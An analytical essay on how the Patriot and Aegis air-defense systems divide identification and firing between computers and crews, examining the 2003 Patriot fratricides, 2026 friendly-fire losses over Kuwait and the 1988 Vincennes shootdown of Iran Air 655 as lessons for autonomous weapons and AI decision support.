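# What Patriot and Aegis Teach About Autonomous Weapons and AI Decision Support

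## How Patriot and Aegis engage aircraft, and the terms used here

Patriot and Aegis are American air-defense systems that can detect an aircraft or missile, work out what it probably is and fire on it with little human action. Patriot is a truck-mounted Army system, first fielded in January 1984. Aegis connects the radar, computers and missiles of Navy cruisers and destroyers, and entered service at sea in 1983. Both have killed people by mistake. Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, in 1988. In debates about autonomous weapons and AI that advises commanders, people often cite these accidents as evidence that a person at the controls is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Whether the accidents support that conclusion depends on how the two systems divide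 the work between computer and crew, and on whether newer software fails for the same reasons.

Armed forces keep the exact capabilities of these systems secret. Watts and Bode (2021), in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, surveyed public material on 28 air-defense systems and found the accounts of their automation vague and at times contradictory. For example, one think tank they cite describes Patriot as nearly autonomous except for a human launch decision, yet Patriot has a mode that needs no such decision. The fullest public descriptions of Patriot and Aegis are older Army manuals and the recollections of people who worked on the systems. Both systems have had many upgrades since, so these sources are a better guide to how work is divided between operators and machines than to today's settings.

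### One track, from detection to launch

A Patriot battery has one radar, up to eight launchers, a power plant, antennas and a truck-mounted cabin called the engagement control station. Only the cabin is staffed during an air battle. The Department of the Army's field manual *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) describes a crew of three: an officer and an enlisted operator at two display consoles, and a communications operator. A battalion control station, where a tactical director sits, coordinates up to six batteries. On an Aegis ship, a larger team does the equivalent work in the combat information center. Separate sailors run the radar, listen for radar emissions from aircraft, query transponders and control the missiles, and a tactical action officer makes most of the major decisions.

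A battery's computer steers its radar beam electronically, without rotating the antenna. When an aircraft enters the airspace the battery covers, the computer uses the radar echoes to build a track, which is the system's running record of one object's position, speed, altitude and assigned identity. The crew has already switched on and pointed the radar, and does nothing more at this stage. They work inside a closed shelter and see the aircraft only as a symbol with numbers attached. Interference can also produce a track when no object is there, as happened in one of the 2003 shootdowns.

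The next step is classification, in which the computer determines what kind of object the track is, such as an airplane, a ballistic missile, or a missile that homes on radars. Identification then determines whose it is. Military writers often use "identify" for both steps, but the steps can produce different errors. A crew that mistakes an airliner for a fighter is wrong about the kind of object, while a crew that mistakes an allied fighter for an enemy one is wrong only about whose it is.

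The evidence for an aircraft's identity is its track's location and speed, any electronic emissions, and the result of an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio interrogation of the aircraft's transponder. A valid reply supports a friendly or civil identity. The lack of a valid reply proves nothing, since the transponder may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code, and the interrogating equipment can fail too. Crews under pressure have still had to act on the lack of a reply. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), quotes a 1991 Navy training manual that warned of faulty IFF equipment and advised getting more aircraft to look at the contact. The manual told crews to assume the contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came.

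Patriot's labels in 1987 were friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown and hostile. A setting determines whether the computer or an operator assigns them. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, lists the steps in a table where the radar detects and classifies, and people apply outside information and context (Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*). For example, a flight plan, or word that a patrol is on its way home, can lead the crew to change a label that looks correct on the screen.

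The computer then ranks the targets by priority, the crew applies the rules of engagement (standing orders on when it may shoot), and either a person or the computer starts the launch. *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a later Army field manual, gives the remaining steps. The control computer sends a launch command to one launcher, the radar picks up the missile in flight, and the two exchange data. The computer steers the missile close to the target. The missile's receiver then picks up radar energy reflected off the target and relays it to the ground, where the computer calculates corrections until intercept. The newer PAC-3 missile carries its own radar seeker and destroys the target by hitting it. An operator can still abort a missile in flight if someone notices a mistake in time.

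### What the settings change

Kahn and colleagues set the published settings of the two systems side by side, and the match is close.

| Task | Patriot | Aegis | Who does what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify by hand | Manual identification | Manual identification | An operator weighs location, speed, IFF reply and emissions, then assigns an identity |
| Identify by computer | Automatic identification mode | IFF, identification and drop-track doctrines | The computer assigns the identity; on Aegis, separate settings also send IFF queries and clear false tracks off the display |
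| Fire on human order | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Auto-SM doctrine | The computer picks out threatening tracks; a person must order the engagement |
| Fire unless stopped | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special doctrine | The computer fires on tracks that meet set parameters; a person can halt it |

On Aegis, "doctrine" means a set of conditions that the watch team enters into the computer beforehand, such as the altitude, speed and course typical of an airliner, rather than the usual sense of how an armed force teaches its people to fight. SM stands for Standard Missile, the ship's long-range air-defense weapon. Auto-SM carries out every step of an engagement except firing, which requires someone to press a button. Auto-Special also fires automatically.

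Writers on autonomy describe a person as "in the loop" when the process stops until that person acts, and "on the loop" when it continues unless that person steps in. The operator is in the loop in Semi-automatic mode and Auto-SM, and on the loop in Automatic mode and Auto-Special. If the operator does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or lack of time, a missile launches only in the latter two modes.

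The phrase "in the loop" can mislead, however, because identification and engagement have separate settings. A Patriot crew can leave identification to the computer and keep the firing decision for itself. The operator then decides whether to launch but may have had no part in the hostile identification that justifies it. Published descriptions of semi-automatic mode also differ on whether the operator chooses targets or only approves them. The Department of the Army described operators as selecting targets from those the system had processed, whereas in the CSET comparison the computer identifies and prioritizes the threats and the operator engages them.

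In the automatic modes, people exercise most of their judgment before the system starts tracking the target it eventually hits. They choose the parameters and decide that the situation warrants switching the mode on. Governments disagree about whether judgment exercised that far ahead is enough.

Aegis crews can switch on the three identification doctrines individually or together. By contrast, Hawley calls Patriot's automatic mode "mostly an all-or-none operating mode" with few "decision leverage points", places where an operator could influence the engagement logic while it runs. An operator who doubts one label can stop the shot or leave the mode, but has few other options.

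### An automatic mode from a nuclear-war system

Speed is the usual reason for having an automatic mode. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, explains that designers gave air defenses such modes to cope with raids large enough to overwhelm human operators (Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*). Hawley accepts that need but also gives a less flattering account of the origin of Patriot's automatic mode.

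Hawley once asked a systems engineer at Patriot's prime contractor where the automatic mode's engagement algorithms came from. The engineer said the designers had adapted them from Safeguard, the first operational US defense against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was built to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once its operators gave permission to start, the computer controlled the battle. Hawley thinks that was reasonable for the mission, because people will tolerate a very high risk of a mistaken shot when nuclear warheads are on the way.

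Patriot works much lower, in air that it shares with friendly aircraft, and Hawley judges that classification and identification mistakes are considerably more likely there. A mistaken shot is also far harder to excuse. He took part in development studies from the late 1970s until the first fielding. During that period, some in the Army wanted automatic mode as the preferred way of operating. The studies indicated that it should not be preferred against conventional aircraft, and the first tactical guidance was not to use it. The mode stayed in the software because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergency. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews needed it against Iraqi Scud missiles, whose flight leaves too little time for a person to direct each step.

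The evidence for the borrowing is one engineer's remark, which Hawley reports decades later. His criticism does not depend much on it. Wherever the code came from, a mode suited to defending against many incoming warheads needs a new justification when the sky is full of returning friendly aircraft. Hawley says the Army never fully understood this difference.

### Four terms from the study of people and automation

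Supervisory control means monitoring an automated process and stepping in when needed, instead of doing the task by hand. A Patriot operator in automatic mode does this job. The operator watches correct labels for hours, then has moments to spot a wrong one and halt the shot. Major General Michael Vane, writing to Army researchers after the 2003 accidents, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

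Automation bias means accepting an automated system's output without checking it as the situation requires. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong direction, from errors of omission, where a person fails to act because no alert came. An operator commits an error of commission by approving a shot at a "hostile" track without asking whether a friendly patrol is due back. Overlooking an incoming missile because the computer raised no alarm is an error of omission. A wrong shot alone does not prove bias, since a crew with only seconds to act and no other source of information could not have checked.

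Brittleness is a system's tendency to fail sharply in situations its designers did not provide for. A rule that recognizes missiles by their speed and steep descent may work on every missile in the test set but also misclassify a friendly jet diving toward its base as a missile. The software applies the rule as its engineers wrote it, so Hawley assigns the ambiguous cases to human operators, "if they have the time and expertise".

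Calibrated trust means relying on a system only as much as its reliability in the given situation warrants. A crew with calibrated trust might let the computer handle a volley of ballistic missiles but question its label on a lone track near a friendly airfield. Too little trust is also dangerous, because an operator who insists on examining every track in a mass raid will let some missiles through.

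### Three kinds of machine

The Patriot and Aegis functions in these accounts follow written conditions. Software that uses such conditions to label a track is called a rule-based classifier. Work on older autonomous weapons describes a related technique, in which the weapon compares a possible target's features with a library of approved targets and does not attack if it finds no match. In principle, an engineer can trace a wrong label to the condition or library entry that produced it.

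A learned classifier has no such list, because engineers create it by running a training procedure on example data, which produces software whose labels fit the examples. Nobody wrote down the boundary between airliner and bomber, so investigators can't look it up after an accident. The typical hazard is distribution shift, a difference between the data a system met in training or testing and the data it meets in use. A classifier trained on one region's air traffic may do worse on another's, and nothing on the screen would show it.

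A language model is also a learned system, but it produces text. In a headquarters, it might summarize intelligence reports, answer an officer's question or draft options. Used this way, it is a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person. Its errors are plausible sentences that may mix a true report with a false inference, and the reader has to distinguish the two.

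One installation can contain all three. A learned classifier could feed its labels into a written engagement rule, and a language model could then describe the result to a commander. Someone told only that the installation is "AI-enabled" learns little about which part might fail, or how.

### When a lesson carries over

Hawley objects to the attitude that automation has improved and the old experience no longer applies. He argues that the hard part of these systems was always the job they leave to people, and that newer technology leaves them much the same job. Work, who is more hopeful, cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted, and human operators made most of the mistakes. He expects better AI to reduce such errors. Both can be right, because they address different causes of failure.

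A lesson from Patriot or Aegis applies to a new system if the cause of the original failure is also present there. Suppose a crew fired on a friendly aircraft because it had only a few seconds to decide and no second source of information. A learned classifier may mislabel aircraft less often, but it doesn't help the crew catch the remaining errors, so the lesson still applies. If the cause was instead an overly broad written rule, engineers could fix the older system by finding the rule and narrowing it. They can't do this with a learned classifier, which contains no such rule. The classifier might still produce the same wrong label because of distribution shift, but investigators would need different evidence to show this, and engineers would need a different fix.

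The answer can also depend on how people use the same machine. A staff officer who asks a language model for options the evening before an operation has hours to check them against the underlying reports. A watch officer who reads the same model's summary while a missile is inbound is under the same time pressure as the operators in the air-defense cases.

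## The 2003 Patriot shootdowns and how policy writers have used them

Patriot batteries killed three allied airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in two shootdowns less than two weeks apart. In the first, roughly speaking, a machine mislabeled a British Tornado and the person in charge accepted the label. Writers on autonomous weapons often describe the second shootdown, of a US Navy F/A-18, the same way. That description fits less well, because the official account and the one policy writers tend to use differ on whether anyone meant to fire.

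### The Tornado

Late on the night of March 22, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The pilot had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar emissions, coming directly at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

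This sequence comes from a Royal Air Force board of inquiry, as summarized publicly in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The board found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement, which allowed them to shoot at an anti-radiation missile in self-defense. It objected to the rules themselves and to the criteria the computer used to identify such a missile. Those criteria were broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a jet descending toward its base met them. The board wanted much tighter criteria based on the known Iraqi threat.

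A reply from the Tornado's transponder would have prevented the engagement. Ground crew had tested the aircraft's encrypted IFF, called Mode 4, before the engines started, and it worked. Yet the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that might not have shown up in the cockpit, so the crew had no reason to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF. Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for it.

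The battery may have lacked those codes because its communications were poor. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it reached battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighboring battery. The crew therefore had little idea what else was flying nearby. The board thought they would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder if they had known more about the surrounding air traffic.

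The board called this isolation "autonomous Patriot battery operation", meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the machine was acting autonomously. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* lists the autonomous operation of Patriot batteries among the causes, and readers could easily misread the word in an article about AI.

American investigators put more weight on the aircraft. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which oversees American operations in the Middle East, concluded that a transponder failure led Patriot to misidentify the jet and that the crew was not negligent. On the same day, the British defense minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that no single cause was to blame and named the transponder as one of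 several factors (Caplin, 2004). The findings are compatible, but the American emphasis suggests fixing transponders, while the British findings also suggest changing the missile criteria, the rules of engagement, the crews' training and the routes that aircraft fly home.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives the decision time as under 10 seconds, while the British board gives one minute. The two figures may measure different intervals, but neither Hawley nor the board explains which interval was measured. The public summaries don't name the engagement mode, but later writers say it was semi-automatic, which is consistent with the British statement that the crew launched the missile.

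### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby as a precaution, according to Hawley. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. This was meant to give people a second look before they fired.

On April 2, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. In Hawley's account, there was no missile, only a false radar track produced by electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which the director either didn't know or forgot under pressure. Once the launchers were ready, the first available one fired without a further order. The PAC-3 missile switched on its own seeker as it neared the supposed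 target, found no ballistic missile and homed on a nearby F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

CENTCOM gave a different account in December 2004. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command center, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also took the jet for a missile and decided that it was the target. Each report made the other posts more confident. The command center then ordered two missiles launched. CENTCOM did not explain how all three posts confused a jet with a much faster missile. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, CENTCOM's investigators also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the investigators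 gave no details.

The two versions of the order may describe the same event. Hawley calls the director's words "tantamount to an order to engage", and CENTCOM may have reported their effect as if it were the intention. The accounts of the radar track are harder to reconcile, because the track either came from the aircraft or was false. In 2007 Hawley wrote that Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, which matches CENTCOM's account. In his 2017 account, the track was false and the aircraft happened to be nearby. The Army's full investigation is classified, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

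The accounts also differ on blame. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended that the tactical director receive a general officer's reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the board was judging with hindsight. CENTCOM announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both accounts can be true if the Army did not follow the board's recommendation.

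### From accident to precedent

Hawley had worried about such an accident for years. In 1992, when the Army was pleased with Patriot's automatic mode after the Gulf War, he wrote a paper that applied existing research on people and automation to air defense. He argued for caution with the mode and "got nowhere". After the shootdowns he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A senior technical specialist on the investigating team told him it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the 2003 war. The 1992 text went unpublished, and the Army Research Laboratory did not issue a version until 2005, so this praise rests on Hawley's word. Hawley himself is more modest about his field, saying that researchers can predict very well what kinds of errors people will make with automation but are poor at predicting when, or how many.

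His 2007 report traces the shootdowns to two decades of decisions. Designers automated what they could and left the rest to operators, without working out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Operational tests then showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully fix the fault, and the warning was never incorporated into training or tactics. Meanwhile, the operator's job gradually shifted from running the system to supervising it, but training and staffing stayed much the same.

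Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), brought the case into the debate over autonomous weapons. His 2016 CNAS report, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, treats the shootdowns as "normal accidents", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued that when a system is complex and its parts affect one another quickly, small failures will sooner or later combine into a disaster that nobody foresaw. Scharre counts three failures behind the Tornado's loss: the computer's identification, the IFF and the human operator. He writes that any one or two of them would have been manageable.

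He mistakenly calls the three independent. According to the British board, the lack of an IFF reply was one of the characteristics that the computer used to recognize a hostile missile. The silent transponder therefore helped produce the missile symbol, and then seemed to confirm it when the crew looked for a reply. Perrow's theory also fits the Tornado less well than Scharre suggests, since several of the faults were known beforehand. The F/A-18 is a better example, because hardly anyone would have predicted that a safety precaution, a forgotten mode setting and radar interference would combine to kill a pilot.

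Scharre's larger argument is that a fully autonomous Patriot could have gone on shooting at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles, because identical machines can all make the same mistake, while people's mistakes are idiosyncratic. He argues that human operators prevented this by regaining control, and he therefore wants a person in place as a fail-safe who can halt the weapon. In 2003, however, commanders limited the damage by changing the rules between engagements, and nobody stopped either missile once it was in the air. The first of those rule changes contributed to the second accident.

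Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) brought the case to a wider readership. He returned to it in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), written during the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use of its models. He gives the shootdowns a few sentences there, as a warning of what happens when people lose control of even simple automation.

Such retellings tend to get details wrong. Scharre's 2016 paper dates the Tornado's loss to March 24, two days too late. The AI Incident Database's *Patriot Missile System Misclassified US Navy Aircraft* attributes an Army weapon to the Navy and describes it as an AI system. These errors are small, but calling Patriot an AI system could lead readers to draw conclusions about learned classifiers from software that applied written rules.

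### Four explanations and their remedies

Writers usually blend several explanations of the shootdowns, though each calls for a different repair.

One view is that the software was too brittle for the airspace it monitored. The British board's complaint about the missile criteria supports this view, as do the earlier tests that Hawley describes. A small weakness mattered so much partly because friendly flights far outnumbered missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. If the software had mistaken just one flight in 4,500 for a missile, it would have produced about nine false missiles, as many as the real ones, and a crew that fired at every missile symbol would have been wrong half the time. The actual record was better, at two shootdowns in 41,000 flights, or about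 one in 20,000, but two of the eleven engagements by US Patriot units, or 18 percent, still hit friendly aircraft.

On this view, the remedy is narrower criteria, along with software and displays that give operators more control. The board recommended such software and displays because it judged that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. Better software would have helped, but that does not explain why nobody caught the errors that got through.

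A second explanation is that crews trusted the machine too much. Major General Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation", and Scharre says the Patriot operator in the Tornado shootdown showed automation bias. If so, the remedy would be more skeptical operators. But this explanation is more popular than the public evidence justifies. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a missile symbol, a failed IFF query, about a minute and almost no outside information. No published investigation found that they ignored a sign that the aircraft was friendly. Hawley also warns against blaming the operators too much, because they largely did what the Army had taught them.

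The third explanation, that the Army taught its crews to trust the system, has the best support of the four because several inquiries reached it. The British board wrote that the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Hawley quotes a description of Patriot's culture in almost the same words, with "without question" added. The Defense Science Board agreed that operators had learned to trust the software. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), part of the history is that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air "have atrophied".

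The Army's own board concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" a system to give to crews with so little training. Hawley adds that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key crew positions. The remedies are deeper expertise, which takes years to build, and different doctrine and staffing. After the war, during an operational test of software meant to fix Patriot's faults, Hawley's team still found simulated fratricides (mistaken attacks on friendly forces) "all-too-frequent."

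Kahn and colleagues develop this explanation by comparing the Army with the Navy. They attribute much of the difference in how Patriot and Aegis are used to the two services, since the systems offer nearly the same settings. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy had several qualified sailors help identify each track, which they could do by hand even with the automatic functions on, and warned them in its manuals that equipment fails. Kahn and colleagues recommend that organizations regularly check whether their policies still suit the technology and the mission. The Army seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. It tested a larger command post for Patriot battalions, modeled partly on the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser, reasoning that two people in a van could no longer run an air battle.

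The comparison shows that an armed force can choose how to use an automatic mode, but it is much weaker evidence that the Navy's choice is safer. The services had different missions and different air traffic overhead, and only a handful of accidents can be compared. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the Navy's approach did not prevent the shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655. In December 2024, a month after their study appeared, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes many contributing problems, some of them systemic, after an attack by drones and cruise missiles had strained the crew and its equipment.

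The last explanation is that no one had a shared picture of the air. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar planes exchanged and matched tracks far less well than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". It also found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. It recommended repairing the IFF, improving the shared picture and setting up safe return corridors for aircraft.

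This explains the Tornado shootdown well. It fits the F/A-18 shootdown less well, at least in CENTCOM's version, where the batteries and the command center were in contact. Contact made them more confident in a mistaken identification, because three posts reported the same missile and everyone took this as confirmation. A data link helps only if it brings in information that could contradict the first report, such as a flight plan or a transponder reply that another unit has received.

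### Did a human in the loop fail?

Scharre wrote in 2016 and again in 2026 that humans were in the loop for both shootdowns. People often shorten this to the lesson that a human in the loop failed.

For the Tornado, the description is accurate but leaves out the most useful part. A person had to authorize the shot and did, but that person had no working channel likely to show that the track was a friendly aircraft, and had instructions to fire on what the screen showed. Adding a second officer in the same cabin with the same screen might have changed nothing, whereas Mode 1 codes and a link to headquarters might well have led the original officer to hold fire. Waiting might also have been enough, since the British board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed.

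The F/A-18 shootdown fits the lesson only in CENTCOM's version, in which people misread the track and ordered a launch. In Scharre's account, which is close to Hawley's, the battery was in an automatic mode and an operator did not realize that "ready" meant "fire". The operator was on the loop, so the computer did not need approval for the particular target, and no one knowingly gave it. The failure was confusion about what the machine would do next, which a clear mode display or a separate fire command might have prevented. A rule requiring human approval of every shot would have addressed this accident, but it would have done little for the Tornado's crew, because the battery that shot them down already worked that way.

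Hawley writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". This describes the Tornado shootdown better than "in the loop" does, though even an expert would have struggled with so little information.

### The case for automatic fire

Waiting longer would have saved the Tornado, but if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, the same delay could have let the missile destroy the battery's radar and perhaps kill its crew. The shootdowns alone therefore don't show that Patriot's crews should have waited longer and trusted the system less. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defense "a substantial success" overall. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. The board counted eight intercepts as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and the missiles caused no damage or deaths among coalition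 forces.

Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that some situations clearly require near-autonomous operation, such as a saturation attack, in which many ballistic missiles arrive together. He describes operators who hold the system back during such an attack as "too closely on-the-loop", and treats this as the opposite of the error made in 2003.

After the second shootdown, the main risk quickly shifted from firing on friendly aircraft to failing to stop a missile. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot units' operations, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defense. A battery now needed specific approval for each shot, and a ballistic missile often arrives before the battery can get permission. Hawley says this took Patriot "out of the fight", and that, luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot. Scharre calls the loss of trust "even more catastrophic" than the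 shootdowns. As far as is known, it killed no one, so his claim is hard to defend. But if Iraq had fired another missile at a crowded base, the restriction could have led to more deaths than both accidents did.

Friendly pilots had also lost trust in the Patriot. During the same campaign, a Patriot radar locked onto a US F-16, and the pilot fired on the battery, destroying the radar but killing no one.

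### Kuwait, 2026

At 11:03 p.m. US Eastern time on March 1, 2026, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the American war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said an investigation was under way.

To anyone who remembered 2003, "air defenses" suggested Patriot. Kuwait has Patriot batteries, Iranian missiles and drones were in the air, and the Tornado had been shot down over Kuwait. The first rumors about the triple shootdown blamed a ground-based system such as Patriot, according to The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026). New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* mentioned both 2003 Patriot shootdowns but acknowledged that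 the cause of the new incident might not be known soon.

Reporting soon pointed to a Kuwaiti F/A-18 instead. EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the initial findings blamed the jet, and a US official said its pilot had fired three missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* had similar information from its own sources, and noted that CENTCOM had never said whether the missiles came from the ground or the air. The War Zone then described footage that appears to show a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shooting down one of the F-15Es at close range.

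If those reports are right, a pilot made the mistake, and the lesson about Patriot's automatic mode has little to do with it. The lesson about the missing shared picture might still apply, since allied aircraft were flying in the same crowded sky during an attack. An automated cue might also have misled the pilot, but nobody has published evidence of that, and the investigation does not appear to have produced public findings. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported in September that figures from the Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, list the three jets as friendly-fire losses, which settles the type of loss but not its cause.

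Another case followed on December 4, when a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. CENTCOM's preliminary explanation is "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). This leaves open whether a person, a sensor or software got the target wrong.

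## The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655 as a precedent for AI target recommendation

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus climbing out of Bandar Abbas, Iran, and killed all 290 people on board. Navy analysts later compared the data the ship's Aegis system had recorded about the aircraft, second by second, with what the crew remembered seeing and saying. The recordings make it possible to distinguish the machine's errors from the crew's, which outsiders can usually only guess at after an air-defense accident.

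That comparison is the core of the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. The tapes don't show what the captain and his closest advisers had called up on their own consoles, which is an important gap.

### Seven minutes

The Vincennes was already in a fight, having opened fire on Iranian gunboats alongside the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery at 10:13 a.m. Iranian time. One of the cruiser's guns jammed at 10:20, and the ship turned so hard to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell around the combat information center. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the July 4 weekend. The crew also knew that a year earlier the captain of the frigate USS Stark had chosen not to fire on an Iraqi jet,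 which then attacked the ship and killed 37 sailors. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) note that the Navy afterwards gave its captains more latitude to shoot.

Flight 655 took off at 10:17 from a joint civil-military airport. Aegis picked it up at 47 nautical miles. As it crossed the coast, a console operator labeled the track "unknown, assumed enemy". The identification supervisor checked the airline schedule, but the flight had left 27 minutes late.

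Military transponders reply to IFF queries in Mode II, among others, while any aircraft can reply in Mode III, which airliners use. Iran Air 655 replied in Mode III, with code 6760, from takeoff until the missiles hit. At about 10:20, however, the identification supervisor saw a Mode II code on a separate IFF readout. Iranian F-14s had used that code before, and he announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal voice circuit. Aegis's file on the track never contained a Mode II reply.

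Fogarty traced the mistake to how the readout worked. The supervisor had selected the airliner as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved across his screen, but the area the readout was querying stayed over Bandar Abbas. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives an F-14 as the most likely source, though Fogarty thought it might also have been an F-4 or a transport plane.

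Another sailor then typed the label "F-14" beside the track on the large screen that the captain and his advisers shared. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept the command team informed, queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III response, but the label stayed. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to show he had heard. Rogers had told his superior that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. When it reached that point, he waited because the ship had detected no radar emissions to confirm it was a fighter.

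What people said about the altitude then parted from what Aegis recorded.

| Time | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded by Aegis | Reported or remembered by the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 feet, climbing | A radio warning to the aircraft gives 7,000 feet |
| 10:22 | 25 to 20 | 8,400 feet at 25 miles, climbing | One operator remembers a peak of 12,000 feet, then a descent |
| 10:23 | 16 to 14 | 11,230 feet, rising to 12,000 | Reports to the captain are correct until about 15 miles, then say the aircraft is descending |
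| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 feet, climbing, at 385 knots | Several remember between 6,000 and 8,000 feet; one remembers 445 knots |

Rogers decided to fire about 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. Bode and Watts put his decision four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. In the Navy's timeline, he decided after about seven minutes, having known of a possible threat for three minutes and 40 seconds. The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, while it was still inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor and a little over three miles from the center line.

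### Why the crew reported a descent

The error is stranger because sailors in the same room were reading out correct, rising altitudes of 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet in the ship's radio warnings.

Fogarty could not fully explain the false reports. He thought the coordinator might have read out distances that listeners took for altitudes, or mixed up the two figures on his display. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously distorts new information to fit that belief. They arrived after the hearings had closed, and their explanation is a reasonable reading of the testimony, but it could not be tested.

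Bode and Watts favor a software cause. Aegis changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, then gave 4474 to a Navy attack jet that was landing on a carrier. Rogers did not know of the change. Anyone who called up 4474 from memory would have seen data for the wrong aircraft. The Navy's timeline partly supports this theory. At 10:22 an operator selected 4474 for five seconds, when the jet was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, close to the speed one sailor later remembered for the airliner. Fogarty ruled out only a different fault, in which two aircraft carried the same number at once. But the operator who selected the track was not the coordinator whose reports reached the captain, so the theory explains some of the crew's memories better than the reports.

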